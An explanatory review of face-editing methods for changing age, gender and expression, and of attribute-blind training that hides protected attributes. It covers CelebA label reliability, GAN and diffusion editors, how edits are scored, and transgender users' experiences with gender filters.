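# Face-editing tools for ageing, gender and expression, and methods trained to ignore group membership

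## Two ways to handle age, gender and race in a photograph of a face

Face-editing tools change how a person looks in a photograph while keeping the person recognisable. FaceApp, a phone app that came out in 2017, can make a face smile, look older or younger, or take on the appearance of another gender. For a short time that year, it also offered filters named "White", "Black", "Asian" and "Indian". Computer scientists have also worked on the reverse problem of building programs that process a face without using the person's age, gender or race. Both lines of work use many of the same photographs and labels, and much of the same mathematics.

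Somebody uploads a photograph of a woman of about thirty-five to an editing app and types "make her look 70". An employer receives the same photograph with a job application and wants the company's screening software to "judge this application without using her age".

The app user wants *image-to-image translation*, which turns an input picture into a corresponding picture of another kind, such as a young face into an old one. An *attribute* is a visible property of a face that a dataset or tool names, such as age, gender presentation, smiling or hair colour, and *attribute-specific editing* is translation that targets one attribute. The employer wants a decision about an applicant. Age, gender and race are *protected attributes*, meaning that people widely hold, or courts have ruled, that unequal treatment on these grounds is wrong. *Attribute-blind training* tries to stop anyone from predicting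 a protected attribute from a model's internal workings or output. The employer's request is harder to meet than it sounds, because the photograph shows roughly how old the applicant is even if her date of birth isn't on the form.

### Labels, and who assigned them

Software can change or ignore age in a photograph only after somebody has labelled which faces look old. An attribute label is a yes or no for one property of one photograph. Much of the research on faces uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. They gave each photograph 40 of these labels, more than eight million in all. The dataset's web page lists 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. The labels include eyeglasses, hats, blond hair, "male", "young", "smiling", "pointy nose" and "attractive", but none is for race.

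Liu and colleagues wrote only that "a professional labeling company" did the labelling. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), an essay on automated beauty contests, gives more detail, drawn from emails with Ziwei Liu, the dataset's first author. According to the essay, the labellers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, from mainland China, and the job took three months. The essay puts their pace at about 50 decisions a minute, which looks too high unless a dozen people labelled every picture. If each picture was labelled once, 50 people sharing 202,599 pictures would have had about 4,050 each, or fewer than six an hour over ninety eight-hour days.

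Some of these labels are much more reliable than others. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently relabel the same 1,000 CelebA pictures. The two disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 pictures, "male" on 23, "smiling" on 141, "young" on 169 and "attractive" on 377. They disagreed about high cheekbones on 512, close to the rate expected from coin tosses. Only 12 of the 40 labels reached 95% agreement. These figures measure how hard the questions are, not how well the original workers answered them, but the original labels are inconsistent too. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate pictures of the same face in CelebA, the two copies have opposite labels for "attractive" in 482 pairs, "young" in 190 and "male" in 12.

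Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, point out that the "male" label records how somebody classified a face from its appearance, not how the person identifies. High agreement about the label therefore does not make it a fact about the person. Park and He also treat "attractive" as the annotators' judgement and warn against reading "pale skin" as a measure of skin tone or race.

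Park and He also found which labels tend to occur together. Heavy makeup, lipstick, earrings, smiling and "young" form one group; "male", grey hair, double chin, necktie and facial hair form another. Some correlations are very strong, such as −0.79 between lipstick and "male", where −1 would mean that each is present exactly when the other is absent. Others are weak, such as 0.25 between lipstick and "young". A model trained on these pictures can easily learn several traits together when its makers wanted only one. This is usually called *entanglement*, meaning that changing one attribute in the model also changes another, usually because the two occurred together in the training photographs.

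### Representations and adversarial training

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. A CelebA picture of 178 by 218 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has about 116,000 numbers, and no single one carries much information about the person. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetical steps whose settings come from training on examples. The earlier steps reduce the grid to a shorter list of numbers, called the *representation*, and the later steps use that list to classify the face or redraw it. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) used a network whose list was 4,096 numbers long.

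Nobody decides in advance what each number in the list stands for, so researchers have to test whether the list contains information about gender. They train a second, smaller program to guess gender from the list alone, then count how often it is right about new faces. With equal numbers of men and women, random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

The face editors of the late 2010s owed much of their realism to a method introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which trains two networks against each other. The *generator* turns random numbers into a picture. The *discriminator* takes a picture, either from the training set or from the generator, and estimates the probability that it is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate and adjusting the generator so that its pictures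 get higher probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, each forcing the other to improve.

In theory, the contest between the generator and the discriminator has a definite end point. If a certain kind of picture is twice as common among the real pictures as among the generated ones, the best possible discriminator gives it a two-thirds probability of being real. Once the generator produces every kind of picture exactly as often as it occurs in the training set, that probability is one half for every picture, and the discriminator can no longer tell real from generated. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, the two networks have to be trained in step, because a generator trained too much between updates to the discriminator may produce nearly the same picture over and over.

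A face editor starts from a photograph instead of random numbers, and its training needs further goals to keep the person recognisable. Attribute-blind training can use the same kind of contest between networks for another purpose, and both uses are called *adversarial training*. In attribute-blind training, a classifier predicts gender or age from the main network's representation of the face, and the main network is trained to produce representations from which the classifier does no better than chance.

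### Three things "blind" can mean

People may call an employer's software "blind" if it ignores an applicant's age. The word can refer to any of three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

The easiest approach is to never give the model the attribute as a label. An employer, for example, can delete dates of birth and train the software without any record of anyone's age. Liu and colleagues showed early on that this does not guarantee that the model will not learn the attribute. They trained a network on some 160,000 photographs to tell 8,000 people apart, using no attribute labels at that stage. They then took individual units of the network, sorted faces by how strongly each unit responded, and averaged the faces in each group. For one unit, the average face shifted smoothly from one gender to the other, and for another it shifted with race. This is unsurprising, since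 both attributes help to tell people apart. Newer networks also learn such attributes. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEMPER* that a classifier trained on the lists of numbers that face-recognition systems store for each person can recover gender, age and ethnicity, although the networks' training did not require any of the three.

A face editor can also change attributes that are not among its targets. *FairFaceGAN* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2020) compared editors on five attributes, which did not include gender or age. Two older tools, StarGAN and FixedPointGAN, could change a face's apparent gender when used to make it bald, and its apparent age when used to edit bags under the eyes.

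A stricter sense of "blind", and the one Alvi and colleagues had in mind, is that nobody can recover the attribute from the representation. They trained a network to estimate age from photographs of film actors, a set in which the women tend to be younger than the men. Although the network had trained only on ages, a classifier could read gender from its representation with 99% accuracy. They then trained a second version to also remove gender, ancestral origin and pose, and the classifier's accuracy on gender fell to 56%. This training required gender labels, so the second network is not blind in the sense of never receiving the label.

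Whether an attribute seems unrecoverable also depends on which classifier is used to test it. Öztürk and colleagues found that the classifier used as the opponent during training can do no better than chance while a new one, trained afterwards on the same representations, still predicts the attribute. They also explain that removal cannot be complete in face recognition, because if a representation identifies a person, anyone who has another representation of that person labelled with gender can match the two and learn the gender.

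A method meant to hide gender can visibly change how a person's gender is presented. In *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018) considered job applications that include a photograph. They wanted the altered photograph to remain a face, so that people could see what the fairness procedure had changed. CelebA contains no hiring decisions, so the label "attractive" stood in for an invitation to interview. Their system altered the input so that, among people labelled attractive, it contained as little information as possible about gender. In a version that worked on the labels instead of the pixels, they examined 647 men whom the classifier had wrongly marked as unattractive before the alteration and correctly marked as attractive after it. Of these, 641 had gained heavy makeup and 639 had gained lipstick. The version that worked on pictures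 mainly changed the eyes and lips, and it coloured in the men's lips.

"Blind" can also mean that the output leaves the attribute unchanged, a third sense that matters mostly for editors. An app user who asks for a 70-year-old version of a woman presumably expects her to remain a woman of the same race. Hwang and colleagues built FairFaceGAN to keep such attributes fixed. A separate classifier, trained to recognise gender, age group and race, processes both the original and the edited picture, and the editor's training penalises any difference between the two sets of results. The method needs no labels for protected attributes on the CelebA pictures, but it still depends on such labels because the classifier learned from another collection, UTKFace, whose pictures are labelled for gender, age and race. The editor does not try to remove these attributes from its representation, because it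 needs them to redraw the face with the attributes intact.

An editor of this kind has to measure race before and after the edit to keep it constant, so *attribute-preserving editing* is a better name for it than "blind" editing. The edit can be only as good as that measurement. After adjustment for CelebA's photographs, the classifier used in FairFaceGAN correctly identified gender in 91% of its UTKFace test faces and race in 81%, but the age band in only 65%.

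Without such a check, current editors can make *unrequested changes*, alterations to a face that the user did not ask for. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 84 portraits and 20 written instructions to three recent editors, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. The instructions included showing the person as a doctor or as a wheelchair user, and none asked for a change of race, skin tone or gender. Depending on the editor, the skin came out lighter in 62–71% of the results. The share was 72–75% for Indian and Black sitters and 44% for White sitters. AI models did the scoring. Human raters who checked a sample saw smaller shifts in skin tone, but they also found differences between racial groups. Unintended changes of race became less common in FLUX.2-dev when Seo and colleagues put a description of the sitter's skin tone, features and hair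 before the instruction.

People disagree about both kinds of tool. Defenders of face editing say that people are making choices about their own pictures, sometimes for fun and sometimes for reasons that matter a great deal to them, as with many transgender users of FaceApp. Critics answer that converting a face to another race or gender means applying somebody's stereotype of how that group looks. Supporters of attribute-blind training hold that age, gender and race should not influence a decision about a job or a loan, even through a photograph, while sceptics think that discarding the information can reduce accuracy and make unequal treatment harder to find. Experiments can address much of this disagreement by testing whether ignoring group membership makes results fairer and whether an editor can change one attribute without changing others. People also disagree about whether consent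 and labelling answer the ethical objections, which depends partly on facts and partly on what the objections are.

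## How editors change a chosen attribute

To make a 35-year-old woman look 70 in a photograph, an editor needs a record of how older faces differ from younger ones and a way to apply those differences while keeping her recognisable. Researchers have developed four main ways to do this since the 1990s.

### Averaged faces

The oldest method came from psychologists at the University of St Andrews who wanted to know how people judge age from a face. In *Perception of age in adult Caucasian male faces*, Burt and Perrett (1995) merged photographs of many men into composites by averaging the shapes of the faces and then blending their colours. Perrett's laboratory later used such averages to change the apparent age, sex or race of a single face. In 2005 the university put a version online, the Face Transformer, where anyone could upload a portrait.

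*Changing the face of science* (West, 2007) explains how to make an average face. The first step is to locate about 160 matching points, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, on every photograph in a group. These points divide each face into triangles. The program averages the position of each point over the group, then stretches every photograph, triangle by triangle, until its points are at the average positions. The facial features now line up, and the program blends the stretched photographs into one.

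Given one average for women of about 35 and another for women of about 70, the St Andrews laboratory's formula for ageing a photograph is short:

*new value = her value + s × (older average − younger average)*

The program adds the difference in position to every point and the difference in colour to every pixel. The number *s* sets the strength, so 1 adds the whole difference and 0.5 adds half.

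Suppose, with invented numbers, that one corner of the woman's mouth is 142 pixels from the left edge of the picture and 210 from the top. In the younger average the same corner is at (140, 208), and in the older average it is lower, at (139, 212). The difference is (−1, +4), so at full strength her mouth corner moves to (141, 214). Colour works the same way. If a pixel under her eye has a brightness of 180 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the same pixel is 190 in the younger average and 172 in the older one, the difference is −18 and her pixel darkens to 162.

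The subtraction keeps her recognisable. Her mouth corner was 2 pixels to the right of the younger average and 2 below it, and after the edit it has the same offset from the older average. West describes a cruder method in the Face Transformer, which moved the user's features to their positions in the target average and gave the face that average's colouring. Applied in full, this would put every woman's mouth corner at (139, 212). Users could also stop halfway, and one option mixed 50% of the user with 50% of an average chimpanzee. The menu also included ethnic groups, twelve years before FaceApp's disputed filters.

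Averaging faces fades their wrinkles, which is a serious weakness when editing age. Wrinkles are in a different place on every face, and no set of marked points lines them up. If each of 20 people has one dark line that lowers the brightness by 40, and no two lines fall on the same pixel, the average face has 20 lines that each lower the brightness by only 2, which nobody would notice. Observers at St Andrews judged the averages to be several years younger than the faces that went into them. A rejuvenation edit meant to take off 30 years took off only 2.6.

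In 2001 the laboratory added a step for skin texture. It measured how strong the fine light and dark edges were in each region of the older faces, and averaged those strengths instead of the edges. It then amplified or softened the edges in the photograph to match. The attempted 30-year rejuvenation now took off 14 years, and ageing added 30 years, up from 14.8.

Psychologists still use the method. *Big bodies, blurred lines* averaged the faces of 50 men and 50 women, then added or subtracted between 15% and 75% of the difference in shape between the two averages to make faces more feminine or more masculine. Skin colour and texture stayed the same. Computer scientists have mostly moved on because, as *When Age-Invariant Face Recognition Meets Face Age Synthesis* (2022) notes, methods built on averaged faces don't preserve identity well. Even when the edit uses only the difference between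 two averages, every face in a group gets the same shift.

### Translation learned from unmatched photographs

A neural network can learn a change that depends on the particular face. Training one on matched photographs would take thousands of pairs that differ only in the attribute, such as the same woman in the same pose and light at 35 and at 70, and such pairs barely exist. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) presents CycleGAN, a method that needs only two unmatched collections of pictures. The paper demonstrates it on horses and zebras, summer and winter landscapes, and photographs and Monet paintings, but it applies directly to young and old faces too.

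One generator, *G*, turns young faces into old ones, and a second, *F*, turns old faces into young ones. Each has a discriminator of the kind that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Training works by adjusting the networks to lower or raise a score called a *loss*. The realism loss for *G* is

E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))]

where *x* is a young face, *y* is a real old face, D( ) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture is a real old face, and E means the average over many pictures. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this number and the generator to lower it.

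Realism alone is not enough. *G* could turn each young woman into a convincing photograph of some other old person, and the discriminator would have no way to tell, provided each kind of old face came up as often as it should. Training on realism alone also often ended with the same output for every input, so Zhu and colleagues added a *cycle-consistency loss*:

E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

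The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two pictures, pixel by pixel. The first term is small only if a young face that is aged and then made young again matches the original. Zhu and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the realism losses. Removing either kind of loss made the results worse, and applying the round-trip loss in only one direction did not fix the problem.

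CycleGAN handles two categories at a time. To translate between any two of four categories, its users would have to train twelve generators. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, replaced them all with one generator that takes the photograph together with a label for the result, such as "blond", "female" or "old". They trained it on the CelebA photographs, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, in about a day on one graphics card. Their discriminator also classifies each picture by hair colour, gender and age, and the generator's loss has three parts:

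*realism loss + 1 × classification loss + 10 × cycle-consistency loss*

The classification loss is −log p, where *p* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the requested label for the edited picture. If the requested label is "old", the loss is 0.11 when the classifier assigns it a probability of 90% and 2.3 when it assigns 10%.

*StarGAN*'s three losses prevent different failures. The realism loss penalises pictures that don't look like photographs, and the cycle-consistency loss penalises edits that lose the person's identity. The classification loss stops the network from returning the photograph unchanged, which would satisfy the other two losses. *CerfGAN* (2018) reports that StarGAN without the classification loss returned pictures very close to its inputs in a test with sketches and photographs of faces. The same paper points out that the classification loss keeps shrinking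 as an edited face moves further past the classifier's boundary, which encourages exaggeration, such as making an "old" face look very old.

The cycle-consistency loss also compares the original photograph only with the face after the round trip, not with the aged face that the user will see. The generator can therefore change the shape of the woman's nose when it ages her face and restore it on the way back without increasing this loss, which is one source of unrequested changes.

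### Directions in a generator's representation

*StarGAN* could edit only attributes chosen before training. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) showed that a generator trained only to produce random faces can edit them without further training. The generator makes each face from a list of numbers, and nearby lists give similar faces. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) describes a flat boundary in the space of all possible lists that mostly separates those that produce old faces from those that produce young ones.

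To find the boundary, researchers label many generated faces as old or young and fit a simple classifier to their lists. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the "age" direction. With *z* for the face's list, *n* for the direction (scaled to length 1) and *α* for the amount of change, the edit is

z′ = z + αn

and the generator then draws the face for the new list. A negative *α* makes the face younger. Real lists have at least 512 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Take a face at (0.5, −1.0) and an age direction of (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them gives −0.5, so the face is half a unit inside the young side. With *α* = 2 it moves to (1.7, 0.6), which is 1.5 units inside the old side. Other directions add a smile, change gender presentation or put on glasses.

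Like the St Andrews formula, this one adds a multiple of a difference between groups. The St Andrews method adds it to pixels and feature points, while this one adds it to a representation from which the generator redraws the whole face, so wrinkles come out sharp.

The redrawing is also the method's weak point when editing real photographs. The program must first find a list from which the generator reproduces the photograph, and no list does so exactly. *Production-Ready Face Re-Aging for Visual Effects* (Zoss, Chandran and colleagues, 2022) explains that the generator cannot represent all the skin detail and distinctive features of someone who was not in its training set. The edited face therefore loses some of the person's likeness even when the requested change in age is close to zero. Faces created by the generator don't have this problem, so demonstrations on them make the method look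 better than it is on real photographs.

### Diffusion and written instructions

Diffusion models have now largely taken over. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DiverAge*, describe them as the dominant approach to face ageing. A diffusion model learns by repairing pictures that its makers have deliberately spoiled with random noise. Kar, Ghadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Face Time Traveller*, give the formula for the spoiling:

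zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here z₀ is the original picture, ε is random noise, and αₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number *t* rises. (This α is unrelated to the amount of change in the previous formula.) When αₜ is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the noise in it. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean picture. That estimate is poor when the mixture is very noisy, so the program removes only a little noise, runs the network again and repeats this over many steps. If it starts from pure noise, it generates a new picture.

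Text steers each step. The network makes one prediction with the text, written C, and another without it, written ∅, and the program combines them:

ε̂ = w · ε(zₜ, C) + (1 − w) · ε(zₜ, ∅)

Suppose that for one number in the picture the prediction is 0.30 with the text and 0.20 without it. If the guidance weight *w* is 3, the combined value is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The method again adds a multiple of a difference, here three times 0.10, to the prediction made without the text. The combined value overshoots the prediction made with the text, which makes the result follow the words more closely.

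To tie the result to a particular photograph, FaceTT, the ageing system that Kar and colleagues built, first uses a second model to describe the photograph in words, including the person's age, gender, skin tone and skin texture. FaceTT then runs the diffusion process in reverse to find a noisy starting point from which the network would approximately redraw the photograph. From there it removes noise twice in parallel, once with a description of the person at their present age and once with a description at the target age.

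The run at her present age should lead back to the original photograph, so any gap between the two is an error. FaceTT corrects that run in full and applies a weaker, mixed correction to the older version. The correction shrinks as the angle between the two paths grows, and 30% of it remains at one radian (about 57 degrees). FaceTT also copies some of the network's attention weights from one run to the other. These weights determine which parts of the input affect each region of the picture. Kar and colleagues found that the weights linking words to regions mostly controlled wrinkles, skin tone and hair colour, while the weights linking regions to each other preserved the face's geometry, expression and identity. FaceTT copies the word-to-region weights early in the process and the region-to-region weights late, and blends old and new weights in between. The edit takes about 5 seconds, compared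 with 130 for FADING, an earlier diffusion editor.

Kar and colleagues' prompts describe the finished picture, but an app user would rather describe the change, as in "make her look 70". InstructPix2Pix, released in 2022 by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, was an early editor that took such instructions. It uses the original photograph as an extra input at every step. It has separate guidance weights for the photograph and the instruction, so a user can balance the strength of the edit against likeness to the original.

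Anyone can now use such editors. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, name Google's Nano Banana as a popular text-guided diffusion model, and FaceApp and Photoshop as popular face-editing applications. They don't link either app to a particular method, and a company can replace the model in its app without telling users. In their comparison, generators of the *StarGAN* era can make many kinds of edit but often give unstable results. Models that fit a three-dimensional head to the photograph give stable results but can change only pose and expression, while text-guided models can make varied edits with stable results.

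Nair and colleagues tested six text-guided models on about a million edited images. Most handled hair, hats and glasses well but had trouble turning the head. They did not test ageing or gender edits, and they left out expressions because these are hard to score. Success with a new hairstyle is therefore weak evidence that the same model can age a face by 35 years.

### Expression and gender

Expressions are much easier to photograph than ageing, because one person can produce all of them in an afternoon. The Radboud Faces Database, which Choi and colleagues used alongside CelebA, has 4,824 pictures of 67 people making eight expressions, each with three gaze directions and from three camera angles. CelebA has no labels for anger or fear, and the Radboud pictures have none for hair colour. Choi and colleagues trained one network on both datasets by adding a marker to show which dataset's labels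 applied, so that the network ignored the others. The network could then make a celebrity in a CelebA picture look angry, using what it had learned from the Radboud pictures.

A label such as "angry" doesn't let a user choose how angry a face looks or which part of it shows the anger. The Facial Action Coding System, which psychologists use to describe expressions, breaks them into *action units*, each a movement by one muscle or a small group, such as raising the inner eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the lips. GANimation, a 2018 editor, took a strength for each action unit as its target instead of a single label. A user could raise the lip corners by a third without moving the brows, or combine units into expressions that have no name. GANimation also produced a mask marking which pixels to redraw and which to copy from the original, so the hair and background could stay unchanged.

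Strohm, Bâce and Bulling, in *UP-FacE*, get similar control from geometry, without expression labels. They define 23 measurements from points on the face. "Mouth openness", for example, is the vertical distance between a point on the upper lip and one on the lower. Their network takes the current and desired values and calculates the direction and distance to move the face's representation. The user sets a slider from 0 to 1, and for mouth openness, 0 means shut. With the older latent directions, users had to find the right *α* by trial and error.

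Training penalises changes in the other 22 measurements, but the penalty is lower for any that correlate with the chosen one. If two measurements have a correlation of 0.8 in real faces, only a fifth of the penalty remains. Strohm and colleagues lowered the penalty because human anatomy ties some features together. As a result, the network can also reproduce any correlation in the photographs used to calculate these figures, whether or not anatomy caused it.

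Gender has no comparable set of anatomical units, and editors have relied on a two-valued label. *StarGAN* used CelebA's label, which is a judgement made from appearance. The classification loss rewards the generator for producing whatever features the classifier uses to separate the two groups. Lipstick is one of the best clues to the label in CelebA, so a generator can meet a request for "female" partly by adding lipstick.

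Averaged faces and latent directions allow intermediate amounts, such as 30% of the way from the female average to the male one. But a slider can only reach looks on the line between two groups that somebody defined in advance. A user can describe other looks in a written instruction, such as a softer jaw and short hair, though whether the model can produce them depends on the captions and pictures it learned from.

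### Ageing and Disney's synthetic families

An ageing editor has to change the shape of a face as well as its surface. Ears and noses grow, lips thin, muscles slacken and skin sags, while wrinkles and blotches appear. Film studios have long had artists paint these changes frame by frame, which can take days for a single shot. Training a network to make them is difficult because of the lack of paired photographs showing the same person at different ages.

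Zoss and colleagues, at Disney's research laboratory, built the pairs from synthetic faces, because latent editing works well on them. They generated faces for 2,000 invented people and used an existing latent editor, SAM, to produce each person at 14 ages between 18 and 85. Every combination of a starting age and a target age makes a training pair, including those with no change of age, so each person supplied 14 × 14 = 196 pairs, or 392,000 in all. The pose, lighting, expression and background are meant to be the same within a pair.

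With pairs available, the training no longer needs a round trip, because the correct answer is known. Disney's network, FRAN, receives the photograph, the person's present age and the target age. Its output is a small number to add to each colour value of each pixel:

*aged picture = original picture + predicted changes*

Training uses three losses: the pixel-by-pixel difference between the output and the correct answer, a measure of how different the two would look to a person, and a discriminator's score for how realistic the output is for the target age. FRAN only adds changes to the original image, so it doesn't have to redraw the person from a list of numbers. It takes the ages as maps with a value for every pixel, so an artist can age the skin around the eyes without changing the mouth.

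Zoss and colleagues measured likeness by comparing the lists of numbers a face-recognition network produced for the original and edited faces. Across 100 generated faces, the average distance between the two lists was 0.616 for FRAN and 0.839 for SAM, the method used to make FRAN's training pairs. In a user study comparing FRAN with four other methods, most of the 32 participants preferred FRAN both for likeness and for reaching the target age.

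The results for real photographs are more mixed. FRAN missed the target age by an average of 21% for 50 real faces, compared with 13% for 50 generated ones. At a target age of 60, a 21% error is nearly 13 years. But the real faces stayed closer to their originals, at a distance of 0.40 compared with 0.64, which would fit with FRAN changing them less.

Some of FRAN's limits come from its training pairs. It does not turn hair grey, because hair did not go grey in the pairs, and it does not cover children, because their heads would have to change shape too much. Muquet et al. (2023), in *Video Face Re-Aging*, found unnatural wrinkles around the eyes when FRAN made old faces younger. They report that their own method handles faces seen from the side better than FRAN does.

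More recent systems question whether there is one right answer to copy. Sun, smoking, illness and luck all affect how somebody looks at 70. Zou and colleagues built *DiverAge* to produce several plausible older faces for each photograph, differing in details such as wrinkles and pigmentation. Where photographs of the person at both ages exist, *MYSTIQUE* (2026) uses those. This system puts one person's identity onto another image's pose and expression. It computes a code from photographs of the person when young and another from photographs taken decades later, then blends them:

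C(τ) = (1 − τ) · C(younger) + τ · C(older)

As τ rises from 0 to 1, the face gradually ages while the pose, expression, hair and background stay close to the image that supplied them. The direction of change comes from one person's own ageing rather than from a population average. The demonstration covers four people, and the method cannot predict how a person will look at later ages for which no photographs exist.

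### Measuring the new age and the old identity

No photograph yet shows how a person will look at 70, so researchers use other software to score ageing editors. An age estimator estimates how old each edited face looks, and the age error is the average gap between that estimate and the target age. To measure how well an edit preserves identity, most recent papers use a face-recognition network such as ArcFace, which turns each face into a list of numbers. They compare the lists for the original and edited faces by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

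Each score is easy to improve at the expense of the other. An editor that returned the photograph unchanged would have perfect identity and would fail completely on age. In Kar and colleagues' study with 35 participants, an older method called HRFAE got the best ratings for likeness largely because it hardly aged anyone. Zou and colleagues' comparison of six methods shows the same tension:

| Method | Average age error, in years | Identity similarity |
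|---|---|---|
| AgeTransGAN | 6.73 | 0.583 |
| DiverAge | 3.09 | 0.543 |
| DLFS | 4.21 | 0.527 |
| LATS | 4.55 | 0.462 |
| SAM | 4.78 | 0.421 |
| CUSP | 2.91 | 0.337 |

CUSP came closest to the target age but preserved identity worst, while AgeTransGAN did the reverse. DiverAge was close to the best on both. These errors can't be compared with those in other papers. Kar and colleagues also tested CUSP, but on different photographs and with a different procedure, and its average error was 16.4 years. FaceTT had the lowest error in that test, 11.4 years, which is still much higher than the errors in the table.

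Age estimators also give different ages for the same faces. Kar and colleagues chose real photographs that one estimator had put at 60, and a second estimator put them at 65.1 on average. They then aged young faces to 60 and scored the results with the second estimator, which put FaceTT's faces at 62.1, CUSP's at 57.6 and FADING's at 69.9. Measured against the target of 60, FaceTT is off by 2.1 years, CUSP by 2.4 and FADING by 9.9. Measured against 65.1, the second estimator's average for the real photographs, FaceTT is off by 3.0 years, FADING by 4.8 and CUSP by 7.5. FaceTT is closest either way, but CUSP drops from a close second to last.

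Averages can also hide failures to preserve identity. Suppose one editor produces three faces with similarity scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another produces three faces that each score 0.7. Both editors average 0.7, but one of the first editor's faces no longer looks like the same person. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) therefore reports both the mean and a match rate, the share of edited faces whose similarity reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the first editor would score 67% and the second 100%.

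A similarity of 1 is the wrong goal, because real people become less similar to their younger selves as they age. Zou and colleagues measured this decline in photographs of the same people in eight age groups, from infancy to over 70, and then scored each method by how far its series of faces departed from the real pattern. If real photographs taken 40 years apart typically had a similarity of 0.6, a generated pair at 0.9 would be as wrong as a pair at 0.3. AgeTransGAN had the highest identity score in the table but did worst on this measure of the five methods compared. DiverAge did best, with an average departure of 0.056, against 0.086 for its predecessor. But DiverAge steers its faces towards the same pattern while it removes the noise, so its lead mainly confirms that the steering works.

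Comparing an aged face with later photographs of the same person avoids this circularity. Kar and colleagues collected pictures of five celebrities, each at three stages of life. When FaceTT aged a face and then made it young again, the result had an average similarity of 0.80 to the starting photograph. Its aged faces had a similarity of 0.55 to real photographs of the same celebrities at the later age. The test used 15 photographs, so neither number is precise, but FaceTT was clearly better at recovering the starting face than at predicting how the person would look later.

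## The case for offering these edits

An edited face can be useful without being an accurate forecast. Someone wondering about their gender may only want to see how they might look, and a researcher testing hiring software needs two pictures that differ in one respect, whether or not the person in the edited one could exist.

*Editing Self-Image*, a review by researchers who build portrait editors, gives the general argument. Appearance affects how people treat each other, so the review calls wanting to change it "a reasonable response in a world where beauty standards still exist". Convincing edits used to require a skilled retoucher, but automatic tools let anyone with a phone make them. Users can also try out a hairstyle or makeup style before spending money on it.

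The same review cites evidence that could count against the tools. Adolescent girls who edit photos of themselves tend to be less satisfied with their bodies, though this may be because girls who are already unhappy edit more. In a 2017 survey, 55% of facial plastic surgeons had seen patients who wanted surgery to look better in selfies. The general argument therefore rests on people's freedom to choose, not on proof that editing makes them happier. The evidence is stronger for particular uses.

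### Trying on another gender

Bernie Wagenblast, a radio journalist whose voice announces trains on the New York City subway, uploaded a selfie to FaceApp in 2017 after seeing a comedy segment that applied the app's gender filter to football quarterbacks. She had always known she was a woman but had never seen a realistic picture of herself as one. She posted the result on Facebook as a joke, and the kind replies suggested that she might have more support than she had thought. She kept using the app to try new hairstyles and makeup, and came out as transgender at 66.

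Who What Wear's *FaceApp Isn't Just for Fun Filters* tells her story and several others. In 2022, Bela Curcio was undecided about transitioning when he saw an edited picture in which he looked like his father, and he cried. Asher Wang felt better as soon as he saw a picture of himself as a man, although he took almost a year to conclude that he was transgender and not gender-fluid or nonbinary. Ivy Fischer edits photographs of herself before doctors' appointments to help her picture how she wants to look.

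People who are still deciding whether to transition can look at a filtered picture of themselves in private and then delete it, while many effects of hormones or surgery are hard to reverse. But a magazine looking for people whom FaceApp helped will hear little from those who tried it and felt nothing.

Even these users found the pictures misleading. The app gave Wang a heavy beard, which he says he will probably never grow because he is of Asian descent. Fischer, who is Black, says most filters lighten the skin and shrink the nose. Curcio wanted to know what he would really look like, so he avoided the standard gender filter and used a tool that let him choose which parts of his face to change. Fischer also worries that instant results may lead younger people to neglect the slower work of accepting themselves.

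Snapchat, a messaging app, brought gender filters to a much larger audience in May 2019. WHYY's *In gender-swap photo filters, some trans people see therapy* (2019) quotes Savannah Daniels, a transgender veteran, who thought the filter could help people "who haven't found themselves yet". Bailey Coffman, a transgender woman, objected to people posting their pictures as a joke, saying "My gender's not a costume". The filter may still have value for someone using it alone.

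For *Swapping Gender is a Snap(chat)*, Goetz asked 28 transgender, non-binary and gender-diverse people to photograph themselves without a filter, with Snapchat's feminine filter and with its masculine one. Only 3 felt affirmed by how they looked with either filter, and 18 did not want to look like either result. Two reported dysphoria (distress about a mismatch between one's gender and one's body or appearance) from the filter associated with the gender they had been assigned at birth. A 32-year-old trans man said the feminine picture was like "seeing a ghost".

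Most participants thought the filters exaggerated, and Goetz's measurements support this view. On average, the feminine filter made eyes 44% taller and noses 24% narrower. It also gave all 28 people makeup, long hair and smoother skin. The masculine filter made eyebrows 51% thicker and necks 18% wider, and added stubble to everyone.

A disappointing picture could still be informative. One non-binary participant had wanted a squarer jaw and heavier eyebrows. The masculine filter added both, which was exciting, but the face no longer seemed like theirs, and they decided they didn't need to change their own. Fifteen participants said they preferred their unfiltered faces, including nine who had earlier said they disliked them.

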